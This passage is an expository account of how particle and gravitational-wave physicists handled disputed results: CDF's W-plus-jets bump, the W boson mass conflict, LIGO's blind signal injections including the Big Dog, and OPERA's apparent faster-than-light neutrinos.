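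The conflict between CDF's 4.1 sigma for a signal and D0's 4.3 sigma against it was weaker than it looked, because D0 had tested a rate of exactly 4 picobarns and CDF's estimate was rough. In Science News' *No new particle from second detector*, CDF physicist Punzi said it was unclear how strong the disagreement was and whether chance could explain it. A later CDF result supported his caution. When CDF applied its original method to all its data, it got 2.4 ± 0.6 picobarns, only about 1.5 sigma from D0's best fit.

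Reich reports in *Tevatron Teams Clash Over New Physics* that Dmitri Denisov, a spokesman for D0, suspected CDF's model of the background. Rob Roser, his counterpart at CDF, defended the analysis and its internal review, and said the two teams would have to compare their work plot by plot. To settle the dispute, Fermilab's director, Pier Oddone, and the two collaborations set up a task force with members from both experiments and two Fermilab theorists, Estia Eichten and Keith Ellis. CDF's paper had thanked both theorists for their suggestions, so they were not complete outsiders.

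*aMC@NLO predictions for Wjj production at the Tevatron* (October 2011) presented a more precise calculation of the background and ruled out the missing theoretical corrections as the cause of the bump. At the LHC, neither ATLAS nor CMS saw the bump. In *Study of the dijet mass spectrum in pp to W + jets* (2012), CMS set an upper limit of 5 picobarns on any such signal. That limit alone doesn't contradict 4 picobarns at the Tevatron, because the LHC has different beams and a higher energy and would produce the same particle at a different rate. CMS therefore also tested specific theories and excluded two that predicted a bump like CDF's.

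### What CDF found in its own analysis

CDF did not explain the bump until 2014. Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues (2014), in *Invariant-mass distribution of jet pairs produced in association with a W boson*, first repeated the original analysis on the full data set of 8.9 inverse femtobarns and still found the excess, at 4.2 sigma. They then corrected two faults in CDF's background modelling, and the excess disappeared.

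The first fault was in the energy of simulated jets. A jet can start from a quark or from a gluon, the particle that binds quarks together, and the two kinds leave different patterns in the detector. CDF's standard correction made simulated jets match real ones on average, over both kinds. To separate them, the analysts used events in which a single jet recoils against a photon or a Z boson. The detector measures photons and Z bosons much more accurately than jets, so the recoil shows how far off the jet's energy is. At 30 GeV, about 85% of the jets opposite photons start from quarks, but only 38% of those opposite Z bosons do. If *q* and *g* are the errors for quark and gluon jets, then

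- average error in photon events = 0.85 × *q* + 0.15 × *g*
- average error in Z events = 0.38 × *q* + 0.62 × *g*

With two equations and two unknowns, the team could solve for both errors. Over the whole energy range, it found that simulated quark jets needed 1.4% more energy (± 2.7) and simulated gluon jets 7.9% less (± 4.4). By the equations, these errors cancel almost exactly in the photon events, so a physicist who checked only those events would have missed them, but they make the simulated jets in the Z events more than 4% too energetic.

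In 2011 the team had allowed for a 3% error in jet energies, but it had assumed the same percentage error for all jets. A different error for each kind of jet changes the shape of the predicted mass distribution, and the fit could not fully compensate for that. When the analysts corrected each kind separately, the muon events agreed with the prediction, but the electron events still did not.

The second fault affected only electrons. Jets sometimes leave deposits that pass for electrons, and these fakes made up about 8% of the electron events but only 0.3% of the muon events. CDF modelled them using real candidates that had failed two of its tests for electrons. But the detector records an event only if the candidate has enough energy, and a failed candidate holds a smaller share of its jet's energy than a successful fake. The jets behind the failed candidates therefore had to be more energetic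 to be recorded, so the model made the fakes' jets too energetic. The team corrected this with events from a region where 84% of the candidates were fakes, and the electron data then agreed with the prediction too. The final upper limit on the production rate of a new particle at 144 GeV was 0.9 picobarns.

In 2011, the electron and muon samples had seemed to show the same excess independently, but their agreement was misleading because both relied on the same simulated jets.

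These corrections call for some caution because CDF made them after three other experiments had failed to find the bump, so its analysts knew what answer to expect. The gluon correction is also less than two sigma from zero. But the analysts derived both corrections from other events, not from the bump, and each one fixed the sample it was expected to affect.

Within two months, D0's result showed that at least one of the experiments was wrong or had been affected by a statistical fluctuation. It could not show which, but it helped narrow the search because D0 had copied CDF's selection and used the same programs, Alpgen and Pythia, to simulate the main background. If those programs alone had created the bump, D0 should have seen it too. The fault was therefore more likely to be specific to one experiment, such as an error in its jet calibration or its model of fake electrons. If the two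 results had agreed, these shared methods would have made the agreement less convincing.

### The mass of the W boson

The second conflict is over the mass of the W boson, which the Standard Model predicts from other measured quantities, including the masses of the top quark and the Higgs boson. The current prediction is 80,357 ± 6 MeV (1,000 MeV is 1 GeV). A similarly precise measurement that disagreed with this prediction would be evidence against the theory.

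Such a measurement is difficult because the neutrino from the W boson's decay escapes, and analysts can infer only the part of its momentum perpendicular to the beam. They simulate what the detector should record for many possible masses and choose the mass whose simulation best matches the data. The simulation needs parton distribution functions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum.

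For years the two Tevatron experiments, CDF and D0, agreed on the W boson mass. *Measuring the W boson mass at the Tevatron* (2010) described their results at the time as "in excellent agreement". *A precise measurement of the W-boson mass with the Collider Detector* (2013) reported 80,387 ± 19 MeV from about 1.1 million W decays at CDF, and *Measurement of the W boson mass with the D0 detector* (2013) reported 80,375 ± 23 MeV.

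In April 2022 CDF published a new value for the W mass from its full data set of about four million W decays. The result, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, was 0.1% above the prediction, a difference of nearly seven sigma. Part of the increase from CDF's earlier value came from changes in the analysis. When CDF applied its improved track reconstruction and newer parton distributions to the old data, which were included in the new data set, the earlier result rose by 13.5 MeV to 80,400.5 MeV.

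The table compares CDF's measurement with the others. The values come from Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, except D0's, which is the published figure. The last column is a rough calculation that treats all the uncertainties as independent.

| | W boson mass (MeV) | Distance from CDF 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 | – |
| D0 | 80,375 ± 23 | 2.4 sigma |
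| LEP, four experiments combined | 80,376 ± 33 | 1.7 sigma |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 | 2.4 sigma |
| ATLAS | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 | 3.6 sigma |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 | 5.4 sigma |
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 ± 6 | 6.9 sigma |

D0 had contradicted CDF's bump within two months, but it was of little help here. It could check CDF's result only to its own precision, and its uncertainty was more than twice CDF's, so the 58 MeV gap between the two was uncomfortable but not decisive. D0 could not collect more data because the Tevatron had shut down eleven years earlier.

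The LHC experiments supplied the missing precision. CERN Courier's *W mass snaps back* reports that CDF's result led ATLAS to revisit its 2017 analysis with newer parton distributions and a new fitting method. The value stayed close to the prediction and its uncertainty shrank to 16 MeV. Because ATLAS reanalysed the same collisions, any fault in the data would have remained. CMS published its first measurement of the W mass in September 2024, after nearly a decade of work. It used more than a billion collisions, according to MIT News' *Physicists zero in on the mass of the fundamental W boson particle* (2026), and unlike earlier analyses at proton colliders, it did not calibrate on the mass of the Z boson. The CMS measurement is nearly as precise as CDF's and agrees with the prediction.

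### The attempt to combine the measurements

Experts from CDF, D0, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb formed a working group to find out whether the measurements could be reconciled. The experiments had used different parton distributions and theoretical calculations, which might have caused part of the conflict. Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, adjusted the results to a common theoretical basis and worked out which uncertainties the measurements shared.

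The adjustment did not remove the conflict. With all the measurements, the average was 80,394.6 ± 11.5 MeV, but measurements of the same quantity would scatter that widely only 0.5% of the time. The group then left out each measurement in turn. Without CDF's, the probability rose to 91%, and the average fell to 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV, which is 3.6 sigma from CDF's value. The group also found that the available parton distributions generally fitted a set of related collision data poorly, so the common basis was also flawed.

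When the group repeated the exercise in May 2026 with the new ATLAS and CMS results, the conflict was sharper. The probability was 0.06% with CDF and 96.9% without it. Grünewald and his co-authors, who maintain the standard reference entry on the W boson, now give a world average of 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, which excludes CDF's 2022 result. The remaining five values agree slightly better than expected, since random scatter would bring them this close only about 3% of the time. This may be due to luck or cautious error bars, and it is too weak a sign to suggest that the experiments had steered towards the expected answer.

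In *New results from the CMS experiment put W boson mass mystery to rest* (2024), Fermilab declared the matter closed. That is fair for the theory, because there is now little reason to think that the W boson is heavier than the Standard Model predicts. But nobody has publicly identified an error that would account for CDF's value, and the 2026 reference entry does not explain the value either.

### Why two experiments were not enough

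When two equally reliable experiments disagree and there is no other evidence, they are equally likely to be wrong. Now suppose that a third experiment agrees with D0 rather than CDF, and that each of the three has a 5% chance of a fault of its own, as in the earlier illustration. The chance that only CDF is wrong is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5%. The chance that only CDF is right is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.24%. The odds against CDF are then 19 to 1, and higher if the other two would have to be wrong in the same way.

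The third result is weaker evidence if its experiment could share a fault with D0. Adding a 1% chance of a common fault lowers the odds to about 4 to 1. Every W mass measurement at a proton collider relies on parton distributions. LEP did not need them because it collided electrons with positrons, which do not contain quarks. LEP's W mass is also lower than CDF's, but its uncertainty of 33 MeV makes it too imprecise to be strong evidence.

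A vote of this kind can identify the odd result, but only CDF's own analysts could find out why the bump had appeared, because they had the calibration samples and knew how their detector responded to jets. They found that their simulated gluon jets were too energetic, so they could look for the same fault in any other analysis that used those jets. The W mass has no comparable explanation, so physicists cannot tell whether the cause, if there is one, affects other CDF results, and they have no new Tevatron collisions to test it on.

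## LIGO: fake signals planted in secret

Physicists who doubted CDF's W mass could compare it with a theoretical prediction and five other measurements. Gravitational-wave researchers had no comparable checks for most of their field's history. Einstein predicted these ripples in spacetime in 1916, but nobody detected one directly until 2015, and theory gave only a rough idea of how often a detector should see one. If one group reported signals and another reported none, either could be right.

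### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s. Each was an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a tonne, hung in a vacuum, with crystals glued around its middle that turned vibrations into electrical signals. A gravitational wave would stretch and squeeze the bar and leave it ringing very faintly, but traffic, earth tremors and the bar's own heat could also make it vibrate. Weber therefore put a second bar about 1,000 kilometres away, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and looked for moments when both rang at once. In 1969 he announced that he had found them.

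Theorists objected that the galaxy would have to turn an implausible amount of its mass into waves to produce so many events. By the mid-1970s several other groups had built their own bars and found nothing. Weber replied that their detectors and computer programs differed from his in ways that might matter.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the scientists involved, made the dispute famous in *Changing Order* (1985) as an example of what he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a working detector to find out whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, but to find out whether a detector works, they need to know whether the waves are there to detect. In most experiments an accepted answer breaks the circle. If a student measures the speed of light and gets half the accepted value, everyone blames the student. Weber's field had no accepted value, and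 Collins concluded that physicists had settled the dispute partly on grounds other than the evidence, such as the reputations of the laboratories and the forcefulness of one critic.

Weber's critics tested their programs with artificial signals, giving their bars small electrical kicks of known size and counting how many the programs picked up. Their preferred program found these pulses more reliably than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, one that his program was better at finding. Collins thought Weber could argue this, because a calibration pulse tests a detector only if it resembles the real signal, and nobody had seen a real signal.

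Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He accepted that calibration alone was not decisive in this case, but pointed out that the critics had other arguments. Some had run Weber's kind of program on their own data and still found nothing. Critics had also found mistakes in his work, including a programming error that created false coincidences. The most damaging mistake was in a comparison with a detector at the University of Rochester. Weber reported an excess of matches between the two recordings, but the groups had labelled their tapes in different time zones, so the stretches he compared were recorded about four hours apart.

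Franklin has the stronger case on Weber. The unknown shape of the waves cannot explain matches between recordings made four hours apart, so Weber's method must have been able to produce a positive result from noise. Collins is still right that calibrating a detector with an artificial signal only shows that it can find similar signals.

### Two sites, ten milliseconds apart

LIGO replaced the bars with lasers. Each detector splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, up to 4 kilometres long, with mirrors at the ends. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other by around a ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton. An instrument this sensitive also picks up a great deal of noise, including short bursts, known as glitches, that are louder and more frequent than random scatter would predict. Each site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and a cosmic-ray detector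 to record disturbances, and analysts use them to veto (discard) periods of bad data. Many unexplained glitches remain.

Requiring a signal to appear at both sites removes most false alarms. The sites, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, are 3,000 kilometres apart. Gravitational waves travel at the speed of light, so a real signal must reach the second site within 10 milliseconds of the first. Analysts compare the data from each detector with a large set of calculated waveforms and give each match a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far it stands out from the noise. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a search of the 2009–2010 data in which a candidate needed a ratio above 5.5 in at least two detectors, at compatible times and with compatible masses for the objects that produced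 it.

Unrelated glitches will sometimes pass this test by chance. To find out how often, the analysts shift one detector's recording by a few seconds and run the search again. A gravitational wave can't arrive at the two sites seconds apart, so almost every match in the shifted data is an accident. Repeating this with a hundred different shifts gives them about a hundred years of background from one year of data. Weber had estimated his chance coincidences in the same way.

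The method works only if the noise at the two places is independent. If something disturbs both detectors at once, the match appears in the real data but not in the shifted data, and the analysts underestimate how often noise produces a match. This was a problem for the 4-kilometre and 2-kilometre detectors that shared an enclosure at Hanford until 2007. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) explains that the team did not use data from periods when only these two were running, because it could not estimate their chance matches reliably. The shorter detector still helped to reject noise in a single instrument. Because the longer one was about twice as sensitive, the team threw out any event that appeared only in the shorter one while both were on.

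The aeroplane that crossed Hanford in 2003 was a disturbance of this kind. The team had set its threshold so that noise would produce a false event in only 5% of such searches, and the aeroplane's signal barely exceeded it. *Upper limits on gravitational wave bursts in LIGO's second science run* reports that the analysts identified the cause using tests from the same run, in which colleagues deliberately made noise near the detectors and measured how strongly it appeared in the gravitational-wave data. The tests showed that the sound recorded by the Hanford microphones was loud enough to account for the signal in both detectors there.

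The collaboration then had to decide whether to still count the event when it calculated how common gravitational waves could be. Weinstein recalls a "religious war" over this. One side wanted to keep to the procedure the team had fixed in advance, as blind analysis requires. The other side, which included the people who had built the instruments, thought it was crazy to count an aeroplane. Before the next run, LIGO reduced the effect of sound on the detectors.

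Lightning and natural resonances in the Earth's magnetic field can affect both sites despite the distance between them. Both also set their clocks by GPS satellites, which has caused faint artificial tones in the data. Weinstein says the collaboration has found no evidence of brief noise that affects Hanford and Livingston at the same time.

### The rules of 2007

Shifting the data shows how often noise imitates a signal. It doesn't show whether several hundred scientists would recognize a real signal when it came, or agree to announce it. In 2007, on a proposal by the physicist Patrick Brady, the collaboration decided to test itself with blind injections. The rules are in a few slides, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Blind Injection*:

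- **Who knew.** A committee of eight people prepared the fake signals and put them into the detectors. The director of LIGO received the times and details.
- **How many.** A random process set the number, with an average of one over the rest of the observing run. This gave a 37% chance of no fake signal, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of more.
- **What kind.** Other random draws chose properties such as the distance, the position in the sky and the masses, within realistic limits.
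- **Secrecy.** The command that moved the mirror left a trace in a data channel that members could open. They promised not to look.
- **Order of events.** A candidate would go to the group that had found it, then to a Detection Committee, then to the whole collaboration. Only after that would anyone ask the director whether it was a fake.

The random number of planted signals mattered. If the committee had always planted exactly one, everyone would have assumed that the first convincing event was the fake and stopped worrying about fakes after finding it. Because there was a 37% chance of no plant, analysts had to take seriously the possibility that a good candidate was real, and if they found no candidate, they could not conclude that the search had missed something.

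The committee planted the signals by pushing on a mirror at the end of one arm. This tested the instrument, its control system, the search programs and the people. The slides describe the exercise as "designed for our benefit not as part of a requirement", so no funding agency had asked for it.

### What the first exercise found and missed

The committee planted two signals in the 2007 data that LIGO analysed together with Virgo, a similar detector near Pisa in Italy. One was a burst of about 12 milliseconds that did not resemble any particular astronomical source. The group that searched for bursts noticed it, but after long arguments the collaboration did not consider it strong enough to claim as a discovery. Collins followed the reaction from inside the collaboration and wrote a book about it, *Gravity's Ghost* (2011).

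The second signal imitated two objects, of 1.1 and 5.1 times the mass of the Sun, spiralling into each other. Earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston when the committee planted it, and an automatic rule discarded that period as unreliable, so the signal never reached the main list of candidates. The team had planned a second search of the discarded periods for anything unusually loud, but learned the answer before carrying it out.

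Once the analysts knew where to look, they found the signal in all three LIGO detectors, louder than anything in their shifted data. They also found that the ground motion had not produced anything similar. They wrote that, without the injection, they "would likely have pursued this candidate by dismissing seismic activity as its cause". That may be true, but they made this judgement after seeing the answer, which the secrecy was supposed to prevent. The exercise did show that the veto could remove a strong signal.

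There was at least one more planted signal, and the collaboration lost track of it. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) searched the old LIGO data again with a modern program to see how much search methods had improved. They excluded every injection on the public lists and checked the collaboration's internal records for others. The program then found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. Nobody could have found the event earlier, because searches at the time required two detectors and only the one at Livingston had been running. The program estimated that noise would produce a signal that convincing less than once in a billion years.

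They became suspicious when they noticed a glitch at almost exactly the moment of the merger, as if someone had cut off an artificial signal too abruptly. When they opened the channel that records commands to the Livingston mirrors, they found the fake signal there. The committee had apparently planted it in one detector, made a mistake at the end of the waveform and left it off the lists. The fake signal stayed in the data for 18 years, and only the record of the mirror commands distinguished it from a real one.

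Fong and colleagues also draw a lesson for people who check candidates by eye. A plot of the data around the event shows the glitch but no visible trace of the signal, so a careful analyst might well have rejected the candidate as noise, even though the program had correctly detected a waveform of that shape.

### The Big Dog

In the autumn of 2009 LIGO and Virgo agreed to repeat the exercise. *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, a Nautilus article by Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, both members of the collaboration, describes what followed. On 16 September 2010 an automatic text message woke Kanner, then a graduate student, at 2:40 in the morning. The plots showed a loud "chirp", a signal that rises in pitch, as theory predicts when two very dense objects spiral together and merge. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by telephone for about half an hour, decided that it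 looked valid, and sent its position to robotic telescopes, which searched for an afterglow. The position was in the constellation Canis Major, so the event soon became known as the Big Dog.

Everybody knew that it might be a fake. For the next six months they treated it as real, and much of the work went into finding out how often noise could produce such an event. Abadie and colleagues describe the calculation. The signal-to-noise ratio was 15 at Hanford and 10 at Livingston, and no match from the usual 100 shifts was as loud. That showed only that noise would do this less than once in 23 years, because 100 shifts did not provide enough background to say more. So the team took four months of data around the event and used every possible shift in steps of five seconds:

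- The shifted data added up to 200,000 years of background.
- Five chance matches were at least as loud as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years.
- The team had searched six categories of event (three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors), any of which could have produced a false alarm, so it divided by six. The result is about one in 7,000 years.
- The search had covered 0.47 years, so the chance of such a false alarm anywhere in it was 0.47/7,000, or about 7 in 100,000.

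This is about 3.8 sigma, well short of the five that ATLAS and CMS required. The estimate was also conservative, because all five of the loud chance matches paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with a glitch at Livingston. When the team left out eight seconds of data around the event, no match was as loud, and the rate fell below one in about 33,000 years. Weinstein calls these matches the "little dogs" and says there is no right answer on whether to count them. If the signal is real, they don't belong in the background, but leaving them out assumes that it is real, which is what the analysts are trying to prove.

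Other groups looked for a cause on the ground. They went through the environmental sensors, ran a long series of hardware checks, and tried to think of a fault that could affect two sites thousands of kilometres apart at the same moment. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the only plausible cause was a blind injection. Virgo was about a quarter as sensitive as the LIGO detectors, so the absence of a clear signal there proved little. The telescopes had photographed only a small part of the area the signal could have come from, and found no afterglow.

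Writing the paper was as hard as the analysis. About 700 scientists had to agree on the text, and some wanted to wait for a second event before publishing. They argued over whether to claim a "detection", a "discovery" or only "evidence", and settled on the title "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black ...". The Detection Committee reviewed the work independently.

On 14 March 2011, more than 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and about 100 others joined by video. They voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce, and opened the champagne. Then Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, took out an envelope he had carried for six months and told them the signal was fake.

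The analysts had reported two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the committee had intended to plant a signal from a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours the members traced the mismatch to two bugs in the injection software. The committee had used an outdated waveform model, which made the neutron star look like a black hole, and a sign error in the signal for one detector had shifted the apparent position. The analysts had correctly measured the faulty signal, and they recovered the intended values after correcting for both bugs.

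### What the exercise tested

The Big Dog showed that the collaboration could find a signal of the expected kind within minutes, and it exposed a fault in the injection software. It also led to better methods for estimating the masses of the merging objects. Kanner and Weinstein think the most important result was an agreed standard of proof. They write that before 2011 it was not clear that any amount of evidence would have convinced everyone. It is easier to argue about a standard when no real discovery depends on it, though members could not be sure at the time whether the signal was real.

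They also argue that the possibility of a fake made members question their own expectations. Those who doubted that the detectors were good enough to see anything had to accept that a signal might be in the data, while those eager for a discovery had to consider that it might be fake. In his lecture, Weinstein describes a less flattering reaction, which is to assume that the event is probably a plant and go back to bed.

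That temptation limits what we can learn from the unanimous vote. The 2010 detectors were not expected to be sensitive enough to detect a real signal. Abadie and colleagues report that the lowest merger rate their search could rule out was a hundred to a thousand times the rate astronomers expected. Under the 2007 odds, the chance of at least one plant was 63%. A member who weighed these figures would have thought a fake much more likely, and it is easier to approve a bold claim that will probably be withdrawn when the envelope is opened. The vote would still have mattered if the envelope had been empty, because the paper would then have gone to a journal.

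A collaboration that approved every loud event would also have passed the test, because approving this one was correct. To test whether members could reject a convincing glitch, the committee could have added a loud match from the shifted data, which it would have known was noise, to the list of candidates. The aeroplane of 2003 was an accidental test of that kind, and the analysts rejected it only because they investigated further.

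The planted signals also did not remove Collins's difficulty with calibration. The Big Dog gave evidence only about a waveform that theorists had calculated beforehand and that the search was designed to find. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration warned at the time that the first real detection might look nothing like the exercise. It could have been a burst from a collapsing star, for example, and the collaboration had not claimed a detection from the burst planted in 2007.

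A single planted signal was a poor measure of the search, even for the expected kind of signal. When Fong and colleagues ran their modern program on the Big Dog, they got a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 10²³ years, compared with one in 7,000 years in the original analysis. They estimate that, at a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years, the new program would find about 55 times as many mergers as the old one. The figure for the old program rests on the Big Dog alone, because the original team had not measured how its sensitivity changed with the strictness of the threshold. The comparison still suggests that the 2010 search could easily have failed to recognize a somewhat weaker signal.

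### The real signal, and how LIGO knew that nobody had planted it

Between 2010 and 2015 LIGO replaced its detectors with much more sensitive ones. Official observations were to begin on 18 September 2015, but the new instruments were already running well by the 12th, and the staff left them undisturbed. On 14 September both sites recorded a chirp. The signal, named GW150914 after its date, came from two black holes that had merged about 1.3 billion light-years away.

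In the internal technical note *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, Evans writes that many, if not all, of the scientists who knew of the signal at first assumed it was a fake. Mike Landry, a member of the earlier injection committees, told colleagues that the new detectors had no injection team. They still asked to see the channel that would have shown an injection, and found nothing in it.

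Someone could have planted a signal without authority, so Evans looked for a trace that a saboteur would find hard to avoid. In each detector, light sensors measure the change in the length of the arms, and a computer uses the measurement to send commands that hold the mirrors in place. Without interference, the commands follow exactly from the sensor readings. A signal added anywhere in between would make the two disagree. Evans calculated what the commands should have been, compared them with 30 recorded signals along the chain, and found no significant difference.

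Evans also tested his comparison on fake signals. A few weeks after the event, LIGO staff openly injected an imitation of GW150914 into the control system, and the comparison exposed it at once. They then injected another by pushing a mirror directly with a separate laser. The comparison could not detect this one, because the push came from outside the control loop, as a real wave would. But a monitor on that laser recorded the push, and the same monitor had shown nothing unusual on 14 September, which closed this gap in Evans's argument.

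The collaboration also needed a better estimate than it had in 2010 of the chance that noise had produced the signal. This took time because, as Weinstein explains, recordings have to be shifted by at least a tenth of a second to count as a new sample. Ten days of data therefore allow about 9 million shifts, and each shift provides another ten days of background, for a total of more than 200,000 years. That was enough for five sigma, and GW150914 was louder than everything in that background. The published probability that noise had produced it was less than 2 in 10 million.

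Members knew that a low false-alarm rate was not enough on its own, because if gravitational waves did not exist, any event would have to be noise, however rare. Some therefore wanted to wait for a second merger, as others had in 2010. A probable one came on 12 October and a clear one in late December. The collaboration announced its discovery in February 2016. Kanner and Weinstein recall that the work was surprisingly calm, which they attribute to the Big Dog rehearsal. Members reused its checklist and adapted its committee system.

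The many events detected since 2015 have largely resolved the regress, because physicists now know roughly how often mergers occur and what their signals look like, and can judge a detector by whether it finds them.

### The end of blind injection, and the second site

LIGO did not plant any more secret signals. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) report in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that the first run of the new detectors had no blind injections and that none were planned for later runs. Their main purpose had been to rehearse a first detection, which had now happened. Secret signals also caused problems that grew as real ones became common. The Big Dog caused telescopes to search for a source that did not exist and took up six months of many people's time. The forgotten plant of June 2007 shows that people can forget a signal they planted. And if GW150914 had arrived a few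 days later, during official observations, an injection team might have been at work and Landry might have been sworn to secrecy.

Open injections continued, and they measure the miss rate better than secret ones. After each of the first two confirmed detections, the staff put ten similar signals into the detectors. The search recovered 19 of the 20, and the other was slightly too faint at Livingston. Analysts also use software to add large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data, which takes few resources and doesn't disturb the instruments. These tests check the machines and programs, but they can't show how a collaboration behaves when it believes a discovery may be real.

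LIGO still depended on its other safeguard, the second site. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting LIGO's operating budget for the following year by about 40%, from $48 million to $29 million, and running only one of the two sites. With one site, analysts could no longer require a signal to appear at both within 10 milliseconds, or estimate how often matches occur by chance by shifting one site's recording in time against the other's. They would have to rely on Virgo, which was less sensitive, or on programs that can judge an event from a single detector.

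Fong and colleagues' program found the planted signal of June 2007 using one detector and correctly rated it significant. It also found two other events, from 2005 and 2006, that each appeared in only one detector, and it estimated that noise would produce events like these only once in tens of thousands of years. The mirror commands contain no injection at those times, and Fong and colleagues draw no conclusion about what the events were.

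In the January 2026 spending law, Congress gave the National Science Foundation, which pays for LIGO, about $8.75 billion instead of cutting its budget to the $3.9 billion that the White House had requested. This removed most of the financial pressure to close a LIGO site.

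## OPERA: the neutrinos that seemed faster than light

LIGO's members spent six months searching in private for a fault that could explain the Big Dog. In September 2011 the members of OPERA, a neutrino experiment in Italy, asked other physicists to help explain a much stranger result. Neutrinos from CERN seemed to have arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, and OPERA's members had found no fault that could account for it.

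Neutrinos pass through matter almost without interacting, so a beam of them can travel straight through the Earth's crust. CERN aimed one at the Gran Sasso laboratory, which lies under a mountain in central Italy, 730 kilometres away. The main task of the OPERA detector there was to detect neutrinos that had changed from one type into another on the way, and measuring their speed was a sideline. Relativity predicts that a particle with mass travels slower than light, but for these neutrinos the difference is less than one part in 10¹⁹, far too small to measure. The team therefore expected them to arrive when light would.

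Earlier measurements had given no clear sign that neutrinos travel at any speed other than that of light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, cite two. MINOS, a similar experiment in the United States, had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light by 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000, a difference of less than two sigma. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though their energies were more than a thousand times lower than OPERA's.

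### Timing neutrinos over 730 kilometres

To make the beam, CERN fired protons at a graphite target. The collisions produced short-lived particles, which decayed into neutrinos in a kilometre-long tunnel. The team could not detect the neutrinos as they left, so it timed the protons with a monitor 743 metres before the target. Timing the protons added an error of less than 0.2 nanoseconds, because the protons and the short-lived particles also travel at almost the speed of light.

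Each burst of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, 175 times as long as the effect the team reported, and any proton in the burst could have produced a given neutrino. The analysts therefore recorded the shape of every burst that led to a neutrino in the detector and added the shapes together. They compared the total with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos and shifted one against the other to find the best match. With so many neutrinos, they could find the best shift to within about 7 nanoseconds.

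The distance had to be measured just as accurately. Surveyors used satellite positioning to locate points at both ends of a motorway tunnel through the mountain, then measured from there to the detector. They got 731,278.0 metres from the proton monitor to OPERA, with an uncertainty of 20 centimetres. Light travels that distance in 2,439,281 nanoseconds. The uncertainty corresponds to only 0.7 nanoseconds, and a distance error would have had to be 18 metres to explain an early arrival of 60 nanoseconds.

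The two laboratories also needed synchronised clocks. Ordinary GPS receivers were accurate to about 100 nanoseconds, so in 2008 the team installed a more precise receiver and a caesium atomic clock at each laboratory. Both receivers observed the same satellites at the same time, so most errors in the satellite signals cancelled out. Switzerland's national metrology institute calibrated the receivers. Germany's national metrology institute checked the link with a portable device and found a difference of 2.3 ± 0.9 nanoseconds, which the team corrected for.

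### Where the fibre comes in

Satellite signals do not reach a laboratory inside a mountain, so a clock on the surface sent a pulse of light every millisecond down an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre. At the bottom, a converter turned the light into an electrical signal that set OPERA's master clock, which kept time between pulses with its own oscillator. The master clock passed the time to the detector's electronics, which recorded the time of each flash of light that a neutrino caused in the detector.

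The team had to measure the delay at each step and correct for it. If a pulse takes longer to reach the underground master clock than the analysts assume, the clock runs behind and gives every neutrino an arrival time that is too early.

| Step | Delay or correction (nanoseconds) | Listed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CERN: time signal to the device that stamps the proton burst | 10,085 | 2 |
| CERN: proton monitor to the recorder | 580 | 5 |
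| Satellite link between the two laboratories | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gran Sasso: fibre from the surface to the master clock | 40,996 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: master clock to the detector's electronics | 4,263 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: response of the detector | 59.6 | about 4 |

The team measured the fibre's delay in July 2006 using a second fibre. In one test, it sent the signal down both fibres and measured underground how much later it arrived through the first than through the second. In the other, it sent the signal down the first fibre and back up the second, and measured the total time. Half the sum of these two measurements is the first fibre's delay. In April 2008 the team checked the figure by carrying an atomic clock underground and got the same answer.

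Both measurements were probably correct when the team made them, but the neutrinos in the analysis arrived from 2009 to 2011. At CERN, the team had continuously monitored a similar link since July 2011 and saw no change larger than 0.4 nanoseconds. For the Gran Sasso fibre, it relied on the figures from 2006 and 2008.

The analysis was blind. The analysts used settings from 2006 that they knew to be wrong, which made the neutrinos appear to arrive more than 1,000 nanoseconds early. They applied the real corrections only after they had finished the survey and calibrated the timing chain. But the fibre's delay was the same in both sets of figures, so blinding did not expose an error in it.

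### September 2011: publication

OPERA posted its paper on 22 September. Autiero (2011) presented the work at CERN the next day on behalf of 160 physicists at 30 institutions. The neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 6.9 and a systematic error of 7.4. They seemed to be travelling about 25 parts per million faster than light, at a significance of six sigma.

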